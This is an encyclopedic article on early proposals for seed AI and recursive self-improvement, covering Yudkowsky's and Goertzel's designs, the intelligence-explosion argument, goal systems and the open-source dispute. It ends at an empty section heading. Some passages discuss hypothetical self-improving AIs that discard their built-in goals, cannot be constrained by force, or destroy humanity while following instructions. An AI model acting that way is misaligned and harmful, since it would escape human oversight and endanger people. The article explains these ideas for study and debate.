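# Seed AI: early proposals for self-improving AI, and the dispute over open or closed development

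## What a seed AI is, and the setting in which it was proposed

A seed AI is a computer program that starts out less capable than a person, understands its own source code, and redesigns itself repeatedly until it surpasses the people who wrote it. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the term into use in 1998. Proposals for such programs appeared mainly between the 1980s and the 2010s. People also began to dispute whether to build a seed AI in the open, with source code that anyone may copy, or inside a single organisation that controls it, and this dispute has outlasted most of the designs.

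### The definition and what falls outside it

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, a mailing list reply, defined a seed AI as one that understands its source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, the overall arrangement of its parts. Each redesign makes the AI more intelligent, and it uses the added intelligence for the next redesign. He expected this to continue until the AI reached the limits of its hardware or was intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule). Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, his strategy document for building a seed AI, added that it would be "initially dumber than human". This is a large part of the idea's appeal to people with little money, because the programmers only have to write an AI good enough to take over the programming.

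The process in this definition is recursive self-improvement, in which each better version is also better at making the next one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes it from several similar processes. Programs that learn are most often confused with it. A spam filter gets better at spotting spam, but the procedure by which it learns stays the same. Genetic algorithms, which breed and select variant solutions to a problem, also improve, but against a measure of success that people chose for them. Yampolskiy notes that their gains come quickly at first and then shrink. Gains also shrink when an optimiser is applied to itself. In his example, a program that speeds up other programs might gain 20% the first time it is run on its own code, 3% the second time, and nothing after a few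 more rounds.

Some programs rewrite their own code without getting better at anything. Computer viruses do this to evade detection software, and software firms use the technique to make their products harder for rivals to reverse-engineer. The code changes, but the underlying method stays the same. Yampolskiy also doesn't count it as self-improvement if a system runs faster because it has acquired more memory. The system would have to engineer a better kind of memory.

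The hardest case to classify is people using AI tools to build better AI. Each improved AI may help build a more capable one, but people still choose and carry out some of the changes, and the people themselves do not improve. Yampolskiy calls this "indirect" improvement. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started, excludes it by defining a seed AI as one that rewrites itself "without human intervention". The wiki also classes a seed AI as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work, though it may begin with very little ability. If people do less of the work each year, indirect improvement gradually becomes direct, and neither definition specifies how small the human share must be before the label changes. As of 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

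### From the child machine to the seed

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) came close to the idea while estimating the work needed to program a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that the machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". To save time, he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. The first attempt would probably be poor, so the experimenter would see how well it learned, alter it, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix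 it.

In that scheme a person redesigns the machine, whereas a seed AI does the experimenter's job as well as the pupil's. Turing came close to this idea in another comparison, which likened minds to piles of nuclear fuel. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing wrote that most minds produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few produce whole theories, and he asked whether a machine could also produce whole theories. He did not consider this a convincing argument and called it "recitations tending to produce belief".

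I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied an argument in 1965. His essay declares, in the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, that human survival depends on building an "ultra-intelligent machine" early. Written out in steps, with one link that he left unsaid, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
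2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. People managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it could design a machine better than itself.
4. The same holds for that machine and for its successors, and the result is an "intelligence explosion".
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, on condition that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

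The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Each machine may be better than the last, but by a smaller amount each time. If every gain were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first gain. The philosopher David Chalmers later used the name "proportionality thesis" for the premise that rules this out, which is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next machine. Good's argument needs a premise like this but does not establish it. J. S. Hall makes a related point. If people can build an AI that is their equal, that AI could build another equal, but it does not follow that either of them could improve itself without limit.

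Good's essay also starts with a superhuman machine that has already been built. An earlier remark of his is closer to the idea of a seed AI. In 1951 he suggested that a machine would probably go from being inferior to a person to being superior "if the machine could do its own programming". A reader quotes this remark in the discussion under Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" came out of a disagreement about how quickly AI would go from human ability to something far more intelligent. Max More, a philosopher and the founder of a futurist group called the Extropians, had no doubt that people would one day build AI of human ability, but he doubted that an immediate jump to something drastically more intelligent would follow. Later writers called this transition takeoff, "hard" if it takes days or weeks and "soft" if it takes years. Yudkowsky began listing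 the properties of a program that would affect the answer, and the list grew into a design document. Yudkowsky (1998) announced the document on 7 September in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, when it was half finished. One of the document's alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs".

*Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky's direct reply to More, states the hypothesis behind the term more exactly than the definition does. It relates power (the computing hardware), efficiency (how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power) and intelligence. More intelligence lets the program improve its own code, better code raises efficiency, and higher efficiency yields more intelligence on the same hardware. Let *k* be the ratio of each gain in intelligence to the one before it. If *k* is fixed below 1, the gains add up to the first gain divided by (1 − *k*), and the program stalls.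 If *k* is 1 or more, the process sustains itself. *k* is a simplification, since Yudkowsky wrote of slopes and increments and gave no figures, but it captures what he meant by a "Transcend Point", the level of ability at which the gains stop shrinking.

He put that point where the program comes to understand its own architecture, but attached "no great force" to the guess. He also gave a good version of More's argument, that all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence and that this level might be a bottleneck for minds in general. He answered that human brains are wired by a biological process much simpler than human intelligence, so the human case reveals little about a mind able to rewrite itself. This is a fair answer to that objection, but it gives no reason to think *k* is large.

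In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI". Another subscriber replied that a philosophy list had been discussing "Seed AI" about eight months earlier, apparently as a name for artificial life. In *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) acknowledged that others might have coined it again for something quite different. He had used the term in September 1998, before that discussion.

### The mailing lists and the mood of the late 1990s

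These exchanges took place by e-mail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts the history of this community in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. People with futurist interests, who had been scattered among separate groups for cryonics, space settlement or life extension, met and argued on the Extropians mailing list. The list's early politics were libertarian. Its members discussed the Singularity, a word the novelist Vernor Vinge had used for the creation of superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

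By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a mailing list for people who meant to bring about the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, recorded complaints that the older list had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He vetted every applicant to the new list. Because its likely members had more intelligence than money, he proposed to relax the standards enough to admit "any random millionaire" who thought the subject might be interesting. A third list, SL4, was running by March 2000. The letters stand for "shock level", Yudkowsky's scale of which future technologies a person can contemplate without being startled (*Re: META*, 2000). Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one. The people who wanted a seed AI had therefore moved from an open forum to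 selective ones before any seed AI existed.

The hope for millionaires was less odd in 1999 than it sounds now. Shares in internet companies were rising steeply, and some programmers had become rich very young. Linux, an operating system that volunteers had written and given away, ran much of the internet, and companies were growing up around it. *The Plan to Singularity* drew on both. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build, and he wanted outside programmers to share the work, as they had with Linux, and to progress as fast as the early Web had.

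Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a seed AI was the best way to get past the danger. He therefore set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler had described molecular machines that could make almost anything, and Bostrom's history lists the rapid creation of "vast arsenals" among the possible consequences. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were impossible, and both dates passed without the weapons or the AI. But the deadline explains much about the early proposals, because people who believe they are in a race see delay itself as dangerous, and open development looked at first like the faster way.

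Several other people appear repeatedly in this history. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, helped found and fund the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that set out in 2000 to build a seed AI. Ben Goertzel led the company behind Webmind, a rival AI project, and later turned to open-source work. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote on the ethics and transparency of AI. Douglas Lenat had written EURISKO, a program that revised its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. Jürgen Schmidhuber devised the Gödel machine, a mathematical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Robin Hanson, an economist and a regular on the Extropians mailing list, became Yudkowsky's most persistent opponent on the speed of takeoff. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges.

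### Open source, forks and charities

Programmers write source code, the readable text of a program, and computers usually run a translation of it that people can hardly read. A company that sells only the translation keeps its methods secret. Open-source software comes with the source code and a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share it. Volunteers can submit fixes, and the project's leaders decide whether to accept them. Some licences, including the one for Linux, also require anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code. Today's AI systems consist largely of numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted during training. A developer who offers these for download is releasing "open weights", with or without the code and data that produced them.

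An open licence also gives everyone the right to fork the code, which means copying it and developing it under separate leadership. In 1997 a group of programmers unhappy with the slow pace of GCC, a widely used compiler, forked it, and two years later the original project adopted their version. The right to fork restrains leaders, because contributors who lose patience can leave and take the work with them. It also means that a leader cannot recall the code or make others keep a safety feature they want to delete. This hardly matters for a compiler, but both sides of the later dispute would treat it as a central issue for a seed AI.

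Yudkowsky wanted a nonprofit because it could receive tax-deductible gifts and might win foundation grants. American tax law exempts organisations with charitable, scientific or educational purposes from federal income tax, and donors to such a charity may deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The charity has no shareholders, may not distribute profits to insiders, and files a yearly return that the public can read. It counts as a public charity rather than a private foundation mainly by drawing support from a broad range of donors instead of one family or firm. Nonprofit status does not require a charity to publish its code, and companies may also publish all of theirs.

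### What the evidence can establish

The evidence about seed AI varies in strength. A design paper is good evidence of what its author meant to build and which difficulties the author had noticed, but almost no evidence that the program would work. A mathematical proof can establish what an ideal self-improver could do under stated assumptions, but not whether any practical machine meets them. Measurements of a running program show that the self-improvement it achieved is possible on the tasks tested. If a program stops improving, the result is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the method, the hardware of the time or the problem itself.

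Tax returns, budgets and old web pages show what an organisation promised, raised and spent, but not whether its research was sound. The essays and list posts about openness preserve the reasons people gave at the time, and sometimes the exact premise they disagreed about, but none of the writers had a seed AI to examine. With formal models of competition between developers, researchers can work out the direction of openness's effect, but the results are only as good as their assumptions about the number of rivals, the prize and how much a developer gives up by taking care. The record of AI development up to December 2026 includes actual rates of progress and actual releases, which the early authors lacked. It comes from laboratories where people still take part in the work, so it largely measures what Yampolskiy calls indirect improvement, and it is evidence about seed AI only as far as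 the two behave alike.

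## What the early design papers said would be built

Yudkowsky worked out the last step of his plan, a seed AI named Elisson, before the earlier ones. *Coding a Transhuman AI*, the design document he had announced in 1998, describes Elisson. In April 1999, while designing a programming language called Flare, he saw a way to get from the language to a compiler that could optimise itself, and from the compiler to Elisson. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he published on 1 January 2000, lists fourteen steps, a few of them optional, in the order people would have to build them.

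### From a programming language to Elisson

Flare, a programming language, comes first. It would store both programs and data as XML, a text format that lets anyone attach labelled notes to any item. A note might record what a variable is for, or which other lines depend on it. Yudkowsky argued that people think by noting facts about things, and that a language built on notes would therefore be closer to human thought than existing languages. An AI could also use the notes to record what it had noticed about a program.

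The first version, Flare Zero, would have 50% to 80% of the intended functions. It was not strictly necessary for AI work, because Yudkowsky could write the first AI in Python, an existing language. He still wanted to start with Flare because it was easier to build and explain, another programmer could take it over from him, and a new institute would need an early success.

Aicore One was to be a simplified Elisson. Yudkowsky described it as "crystalline", meaning that programmers would write its functions by hand and each would have a fixed meaning a person could read. It would have goals, some ability to reason about causes and similarities, and at least as much ability to change itself as Lenat's EURISKO. It could not learn a new subject by itself or adjust to changes in its own architecture. A company that wanted it to analyse cash flow would write a module for that, and Aicore would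 supply the planning and prediction. He expected the early versions to be slow, and useful for jobs such as finding bugs or moving programs from one operating system to another.

Flare One would complete the Flare language, letting a program inspect its own state while it ran and divide its work among several processors. Aicore would go into the Flare editor first and then, with Flare Two, into the language. At that stage programmers would turn the system libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to open a file or query a database, into modules with labels explaining what each function does and what it is for. An AI with a goal could then work out which functions to use.

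Aicore Two, written in Flare, would come with the Planetary AI Pool, a shared store of material made by AIs. For example, if one copy of Aicore had a heuristic of investigating extreme cases and found that it did better with cases close to the extremes, it would upload the new heuristic for other copies to try. The pool would apply far more computing power to small improvements, but Yudkowsky did not think it would make the AIs more intelligent than the best single machine could be. He also worried that the AIs would find everything interesting in the first two days and self-improvement would then stall, and he had no argument that this wouldn't happen.

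The earlier steps lead up to the self-optimizing compiler, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. After a few years of use, Aicore would have a large library of modules that could read and annotate programs in Flare and other languages. It could use these modules to translate any language into Flare, Flare into fast machine code, and machine code back into readable source. An AI written in Flare would no longer run slowly, and it could read every part of its own code.

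In Aicore Three, the modules would learn to connect to each other, which programmers would have done by hand until then, and Aicore would begin to improve its own code. Yudkowsky predicted that the program would be superbly optimised but still unable to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. It would lack the "fundamental spark of creativity" that Elisson was supposed to have. The Elisson team would explain to the AI everything about itself, from its low-level code to the reasons for its design. They would also give it the goal of thinking better, which meant representing, predicting and manipulating reality better.

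Yudkowsky argued that because a search through all possible designs would in theory find any innovation, a self-modifying mind that understands search should be able to innovate in practice. This does not follow, because there are far too many possible designs to search. The mind would need to pick out the promising ones, which is most of what people mean by creativity, and the plan does not explain how it would do this most important step.

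If Elisson looked able to complete its self-improvement, the team would run it on whatever hardware it needed, perhaps a supercomputer rented for a few days for a couple of million dollars. Chips with a thousand processors would help, but Yudkowsky did not rely on them. He also did not want to speed up the spread of AI into all software, because he thought that spread could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology.

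Yudkowsky's dates were firmer for the early steps than for the late ones. He hoped to release Flare Zero six months to a year after handing over the design. An Aicore that did something impressive would take two to three years, and a business-ready version another year, so he expected no substantial base of users for four years. He called his own "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". His schedule left six years before the 2010 deadline for everything else, including Elisson. He thought it pointless to schedule those steps, so the six years seem to be the time left over rather than an estimate of the work. Even Flare existed only as about 500 kilobytes of notes, and he confessed to "the sin of aggravated vaporware" for describing it at all.

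### Source code as something to see

Yudkowsky called Aicore's modules "domdules", short for domain modules. A domain module lets an AI do four things with its subject: represent it, notice facts about it, understand it and invent within it. The most important module was the one for source code. Yudkowsky compared it to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, and called it a "codic cortex". Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, used a program that plays tic-tac-toe as his example. Applied to that program, the four functions would work roughly like this:

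- **Represent.** The module holds data structures that mirror the program's lines, variables and pointers (a pointer is a stored memory address).
- **Notice.** Small routines attach simple facts. One line follows a pointer without checking that it leads anywhere. Another line only ever receives valid pointers.
- **Understand.** The AI connects these facts to purposes. A certain loop exists to examine the possible moves, and the whole program plays tic-tac-toe.
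- **Invent.** The AI starts with the goal of playing tic-tac-toe and produces code that does it.

Much of the noticing could be mechanical. Yudkowsky suggested running each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to learn what it does. He compared a human programmer, who reads one line at a time, to a blind painter filling in a picture pixel by pixel. Unless the program is very small, the programmer soon loses track of how the lines produce the result and has to reason about what the code is supposed to do. The AI would have all the lines and their features in view at once, within the limits of its working memory.

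In June 1999 a reader asked whether the AI would grow up in a simple simulated world or start with full vision and language. Yudkowsky replied that AIs do need an environment to perceive but already have one in code, which was another reason he called code the natural domain of AI. He had taken the idea of a module from the vision scientist David Marr, who described a series of stages between a flat image and a three-dimensional model of the scene, and Yudkowsky wanted the same kind of intermediate stages for code. A month later, he allowed that other environments could provide useful analogies, much as programmers learn languages they will never use, but he did not think them necessary.

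Hal Finney, another subscriber, had never understood the idea. In May 2000 he compared Yudkowsky's cortex to the "watchmakers" in a science fiction novel, animals that improve a coffee maker by instinct although they have never tasted coffee. Finney thought that improving a device requires knowing what it is for, and that a fragment of a mind could make only small local improvements to code, of the kind optimising compilers already made.

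Four days after Finney's message, Yudkowsky gave the codic cortex a smaller role than the domain module had in the plan. He wrote, "A codic cortex doesn't write code. It sees code." The cortex would notice features of a program, much as the eye picks out an edge before the mind considers that the edge is sharp and could be useful. Other parts of the AI would form concepts about those features and work out their purposes. He did not want programmers to write those higher parts directly, because he thought that would make them too rigid. This answers Finney's objection, but it makes the AI's skill at programming depend on a general intelligence that would still have to be developed.

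The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* raises this point against a later passage in which Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with such a sense might surpass people at programming before it matched them in general. The critic considers programming "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need general intelligence to do it well. Computers are very good at the bookkeeping in programming, but the critic argues that this doesn't mean they will be good at designing new concepts. An AI that rewrote itself would also have to outperform a whole sector of specialists, each an expert in one of the techniques it used. The critic adds that people already get better at programming at an exponential rate by inventing languages and ideas, without changing their brains.

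### Three stages instead of fourteen

Yudkowsky released *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* on 18 May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The Singularity Institute was founded in July, and he added a note to the old plan saying that much of it was now obsolete. He wrote that the institute might not need an AI industry and did not intend to develop the AI as open source. A private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

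*General Intelligence and Seed AI* took over from *Coding a Transhuman AI* as the design document. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, described the stages as follows:

1. The team builds a general intelligence. The program already modifies itself, but without intelligence, by using heuristics to improve heuristics as EURISKO did.
2. The AI uses its general intelligence to modify itself. It comes to understand its own design and rewrites itself from Flare into machine code.
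3. The AI's skills, especially in design, rise to human level, or it gets more hardware, until it surpasses people. The programmers mostly teach at this stage.

Flare was still necessary, but only as a tool. Most of the milestones belong to the first stage. The team would begin with one "choreographed" thought, with all the machinery prepared in advance, using general mechanisms rather than special-purpose code. Then they would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, and later symbols for "three", "four" and "number". They would delete the billiard-ball symbol and put the AI in a situation where the idea was obvious and useful, to see whether it formed the symbol again. Yudkowsky expected it to be extremely hard to get the AI to form the concept of number this way. He admitted that he had left out memory, the senses and a good deal else.

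In the message, Yudkowsky also redefined "hard takeoff" as a climb in ability that needs no significant further help from people and does not stop until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. He thought this was most likely to happen after the AI had a humanlike intelligence but well before it was as intelligent as a person. He wrote that he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a takeoff but did not know which of them were necessary, so he could not promise that a takeoff would wait until he had done them.

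In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that building general intelligence would be 80% of the work. Making the AI improve itself, the ability that gives seed AI its name, would take 10%, and making it Friendly, his term for an AI that benefits people, would take another 10%.

### Five levels

The fullest statement of the theory came from Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper written for a book that Ben Goertzel was co-editing. It divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one below. The milestones with the billiard balls give an idea of what they do:

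1. **Code** is the ordinary program on which everything else runs.
2. **Sensory modalities** perceive things, such as the balls and how they are arranged. The codic cortex belongs here.
3. **Concepts**, such as "three", can be recognised in one scene and applied in another.
4. **Thoughts** combine concepts, much as a sentence combines words.
5. **Deliberation** is a sequence of thoughts in which each changes the AI's mental picture and sets off the next.

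Yudkowsky argued that intelligence has no single essence. He blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle, such as logic or parallel processing, would explain the whole mind. He compared the mind to a body, which dies without a heart rather than just working less efficiently. He made a similar point about evolution, using an imaginary eye that needs five genes. If each gene occurred independently in 20% of the population, only one individual in 3,125 (0.2⁵) would have a complete eye. Complex organs can therefore evolve only gradually, with each new part spreading because it is useful alongside parts that nearly everyone already has. Human designers, by contrast, can plan ahead and add several parts at once.

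The 2002 paper reverses the order of work in *The Plan to Singularity*, where Aicore was to start as a useful tool for programmers and become a general mind at the end. Now the builders first put together a "complete but imbecilic mind", with all its parts present in primitive form, and the AI then uses the little intelligence it has to help develop the rest. If a mind does little until all its parts are there, unfinished versions of it make poor commercial products. The paper's approach therefore suits a private team better than an industry, although Yudkowsky's opening argument is about minds, not business.

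He also wondered why later AI projects had hardly reused the ideas in EURISKO. He guessed that this was because the source code was not open and the design was too complex to rebuild in an afternoon. The first reason is odd coming from an institute that had just dropped its own plan for open development.

Language models are evidence against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's thesis. They acquired broad abilities through a fairly simple training procedure and vast amounts of text and computing power. Nobody designed their internal parts one by one, though such parts may well exist. Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong when he wrote in the plan that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would not be enough.

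### Goertzel's alternative

Goertzel had already developed more software than Yudkowsky had. Goertzel (2001) recounts in *The Webmind AI Engine* that his company, Webmind, spent 1997 to 2000 turning his ideas into a detailed design and writing much of the software. After Webmind, he worked on a successor called Novamente. He agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI should eventually rewrite its own source code, but he expected this to happen later than Yudkowsky did, after the AI had prepared by learning from people.

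In February 2002, on the SL4 list, Goertzel distinguished three kinds of self-modification by analogy with the brain. A brain can learn new ways of learning while its basic machinery stays fixed. It could also gain new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals. Or it could rebuild itself out of entirely different structures. Yudkowsky used only two categories. He called learning "weak" self-improvement and both kinds of change to the machinery "strong".

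He thought weak self-improvement was a poor guide to strong self-improvement. Human culture has grown roughly exponentially, but the brains that produce it have stayed the same. Human evolution also built on earlier results, but natural selection did not become more effective. A mind that improves its own ability to make improvements might progress faster than exponentially in its later stages, or slower in its early ones, which weakens the case for confident forecasts in either direction, including his own.

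Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, tried to define the kinds of self-modification more exactly. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. Self-modification is "noetic" when changes in a system's state make it more intelligent, and "dynamical" when changes in how it thinks do so. He also tried to define "substructural" self-modification, in which a system changes its basic components. A person who learns a new way of thinking changes the brain's dynamics, but a chip that did instant arithmetic would change them far more. Goertzel admitted that the only difference he could find between the two cases was one of degree.

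He was clearer about why the lower levels matter. A computer system has layers: hardware, operating system, programming language, the AI program, and the parts of that program that are easy to change. Intelligent changes to the lower layers tend to have larger effects, and any finite system that never changes its basic components will eventually stop improving.

Novamente's first experiments in self-modification would rewrite "schema", small programs in its own language that control how it thinks, and leave its source code unchanged, according to a passage that Samantha Atkins quoted in the same February discussion. The first version would run schema about a hundred times more slowly than ordinary code, and the developers hoped to cut that to about ten times. They accepted the slower speed because schema were easier to manage. Eugene Leitl, whom Atkins was answering, thought it wrong to be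 so relaxed about speed when self-improvement needs all the resources it can get. Atkins agreed with the developers but added that even human experts had no well-developed method for modifying software towards a goal, so it was unclear what anyone would teach the AI.

In June 2002 Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about whether code or human language would be harder for an AI. Yudkowsky wrote that source code is right next to the AI, while "human language is located in another galaxy". He argued that an AI can experiment with code quickly, use its own concepts and ignore the outside world. Goertzel replied that code is hard because it demands long chains of complex inference, which is why most people cannot program. He thought language requires broad knowledge but mostly simple thinking. English speakers rarely say things like "every man has a dog for which every girl has a special pet name",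 he argued, but programs are full of such constructions.

Goertzel expected an AI to understand people well before it could greatly improve its own source code, and to learn how to think partly by working with them. Mathematics students learn proof strategies by reading proofs, though few textbooks explain those strategies, and programmers learn mainly from other people's code. Yudkowsky asked what algorithm would do the learning, and predicted that nothing would happen if Goertzel did not know in advance how it would work. Goertzel said he had a fairly detailed understanding of how it could work.

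The disagreement affects how fast a takeoff would be. On Yudkowsky's route, the AI learns to redesign itself before it reaches human level, so it would pass quickly from human to far greater ability. Goertzel's AI would learn to talk before it solved the hard problem of rewriting code, which would give people more time. Both men accepted this consequence. Language models later learned English and programming together, from text and code that people had written, so neither man's order proved right, though the way the models learned was closer to Goertzel's picture.

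### Testing a design without a program

Goertzel thought he could define his three kinds of self-modification mathematically. Christian Szegedy, writing from the University of Bonn in the same thread as Yudkowsky, doubted it. He argued that almost any reasonably complex computing system can compute whatever another can, so the kinds could differ only in efficiency. To show a difference, Goertzel would have to choose some tasks, describe them exactly, decide how to measure efficiency, and prove that one kind of system does them faster. Szegedy added that it is extremely hard to prove that a system cannot do a task faster than a certain speed. Goertzel conceded in his March essay that nobody had yet used the formal versions of his definitions in a calculation or a proof.

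Szegedy's standard is useful for judging the other designs too. Yudkowsky's milestones come closest to meeting it, because they include a guess that someone could have checked. He thought an AI could learn tic-tac-toe once it could produce real sequences of thoughts from ready-made patterns and had hand-written symbols for small groups of objects. If a team had reached this point and failed to teach the AI tic-tac-toe, it would have learned that something in the theory was wrong. There is no similarly checkable guess about the creativity that Elisson needed.

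Careful reading of a design can expose a missing step, as with Elisson, or a component that may be as hard to build as the whole machine, as the Foresight critic said of the codic cortex. But it cannot show how much work a step will take. During 2000 Yudkowsky went from thinking the job was too big for one project to thinking that a private team might manage it. No program had run in between, so his estimate changed only because his theory did. The choice between an open industry and a closed team depended on that estimate.

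### What the AI would want

The 1998 design included a section called "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws" (Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have fixed rules against harming people). Yudkowsky did not want to give the AI permanent goals at all. In February 1999 he explained to Nick Bostrom how a program without any goals could still make choices. He called the method an interim goal system, and it can be set out in four steps:

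1. Either some goal has value or no goal does. The AI does not know which, so let *p* be the probability that some goal has value.
2. If no goal has value, every choice is worth the same, namely zero.
3. The expected value of a choice is therefore *p* times its value if some goal matters, plus (1 − *p*) times zero.
4. When the AI compares two choices, the zero terms drop out. The choice that is better if some goal matters comes out ahead whatever *p* is, as long as it is above zero.

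The AI would therefore act as if something mattered. Yudkowsky left the AI to work out what mattered from its knowledge and reasoning. In his original version, the AI would value superintelligence because a superintelligence would be more useful for achieving the unknown goal.

Bostrom suggested making respect for human rights a fundamental value, which the AI could revise once it was intelligent enough. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with that outcome, but he preferred to reach the same goals by giving the AI reasons for them. He feared that an AI with built-in goals would form its own versions of them as it learned, and that these would conflict with the built-in ones.

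Two days later, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined two AIs that differed only in this respect. One, which he attributed to Bostrom, had a built-in goal to maximise joy, without a reason for it. The other had an interim goal system with its reasons written out. At first they would make nearly the same choices. But Yudkowsky had realised that day that his architecture did not need a separate goal system, and that a self-improving AI would probably replace its goal system early on. The AI with reasons could translate them into the new design, while the other might discard its goal as a leftover of the old one. Yudkowsky admitted that he had been "flat wrong" to expect goal systems to last well into superintelligence.

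The example is somewhat biased, since he devised both of the designs it compares. He also conceded that his own AI would shut down if it failed to think the change through. Still, the example raises a real problem for any seed AI, whose goals have to survive changes to the machinery that stores them. Yudkowsky (1999, *Summary*) proposed justifying goals and spreading them through everything the AI knows, so that they could be restored if one copy was lost.

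The first step of the interim goal system had its own weakness. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out that a goal can have value for one person and none for anyone else. An AI might then be right, by its own standards, to break him down for spare parts, and he would be right to oppose building it. Yudkowsky replied the same day that the old section on interim goals was out of date and that he had separated the system from any belief in objective morality. The AI only had to assume that one option was the most correct, and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This fixes the logic but doesn't address Fabulich's complaint that the best option for the AI might be a terrible one for him.

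In November 1999 Yudkowsky was still not worried that a seed AI would become humanity's nemesis. The plan he published a few weeks later required an interim goal system in Aicore Two and a safe, fairly complete goal system in Aicore Three, in case the AI took off ahead of schedule. By June 2001 he thought the future of humanity depended on Friendly AI, and he had written a near-book-length treatment of it, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it can make plans in the real world, however intelligent it later becomes.

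Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would eventually fail. As a precaution, he also assumed that people could not constrain the AI by force. He rejected a fixed list of rules as well. If two political parties disagreed about which side of the road people should drive on, but both wanted fewer accidents, a Friendly traffic controller should find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Ideally, it would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was. An AI that killed everyone by turning the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem would have followed its instructions, but everyone who hears the story knows that this is unfriendly. Yudkowsky hoped to build an AI that understood how people make that judgment.

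This reversed Yudkowsky's starting point of 1999. He no longer expected an AI with no goals to reason its way to good ones, and wanted its makers to aim for benevolence from the beginning. In the milestones two months later, he required the structure of Friendliness to be complete before the AI could rewrite itself in machine code or be significantly creative about its own design, and ideally much sooner. By 2004 he considered even the term "artificial intelligence" misleading and preferred "really powerful optimisation process". The first technical problem he listed then was how to keep a precisely specified property intact in a goal system that modifies itself.

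## What mathematical theory says about self-improvement

The simplest mathematical model of self-improvement is the sum behind Yudkowsky's 1998 hypothesis, in which each gain in intelligence is *k* times the one before. If the first rewrite produces a gain of 1 and *k* is constant and below 1, the total gain never exceeds 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

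When *k* is near 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the predicted limit. If an AI's early gains suggested a *k* of 0.95, give or take 0.04, the limit could be anywhere between 11 and 100. Yampolskiy's self-optimising compiler, with gains of 20% and then 3%, has a *k* of only 0.15. At that rate, its gains would add up to less than 24%.

In practice *k* may change from one rewrite to the next. If the gains run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each is smaller than the last, yet the total eventually passes any number. It grows very slowly, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand rewrites and 14.4 after a million. So shrinking gains don't prove that there is a ceiling, and growth without a ceiling can still be too slow to be an explosion. Yampolskiy mentions a more pessimistic case that Yudkowsky considered in 2013, in which each round of investment returns only the logarithm of the amount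 invested. With logarithms to base 2, an investment of a million would return about 20, reinvesting the 20 would return 4.3, and the next round would return 2.1.

### What the sum leaves out

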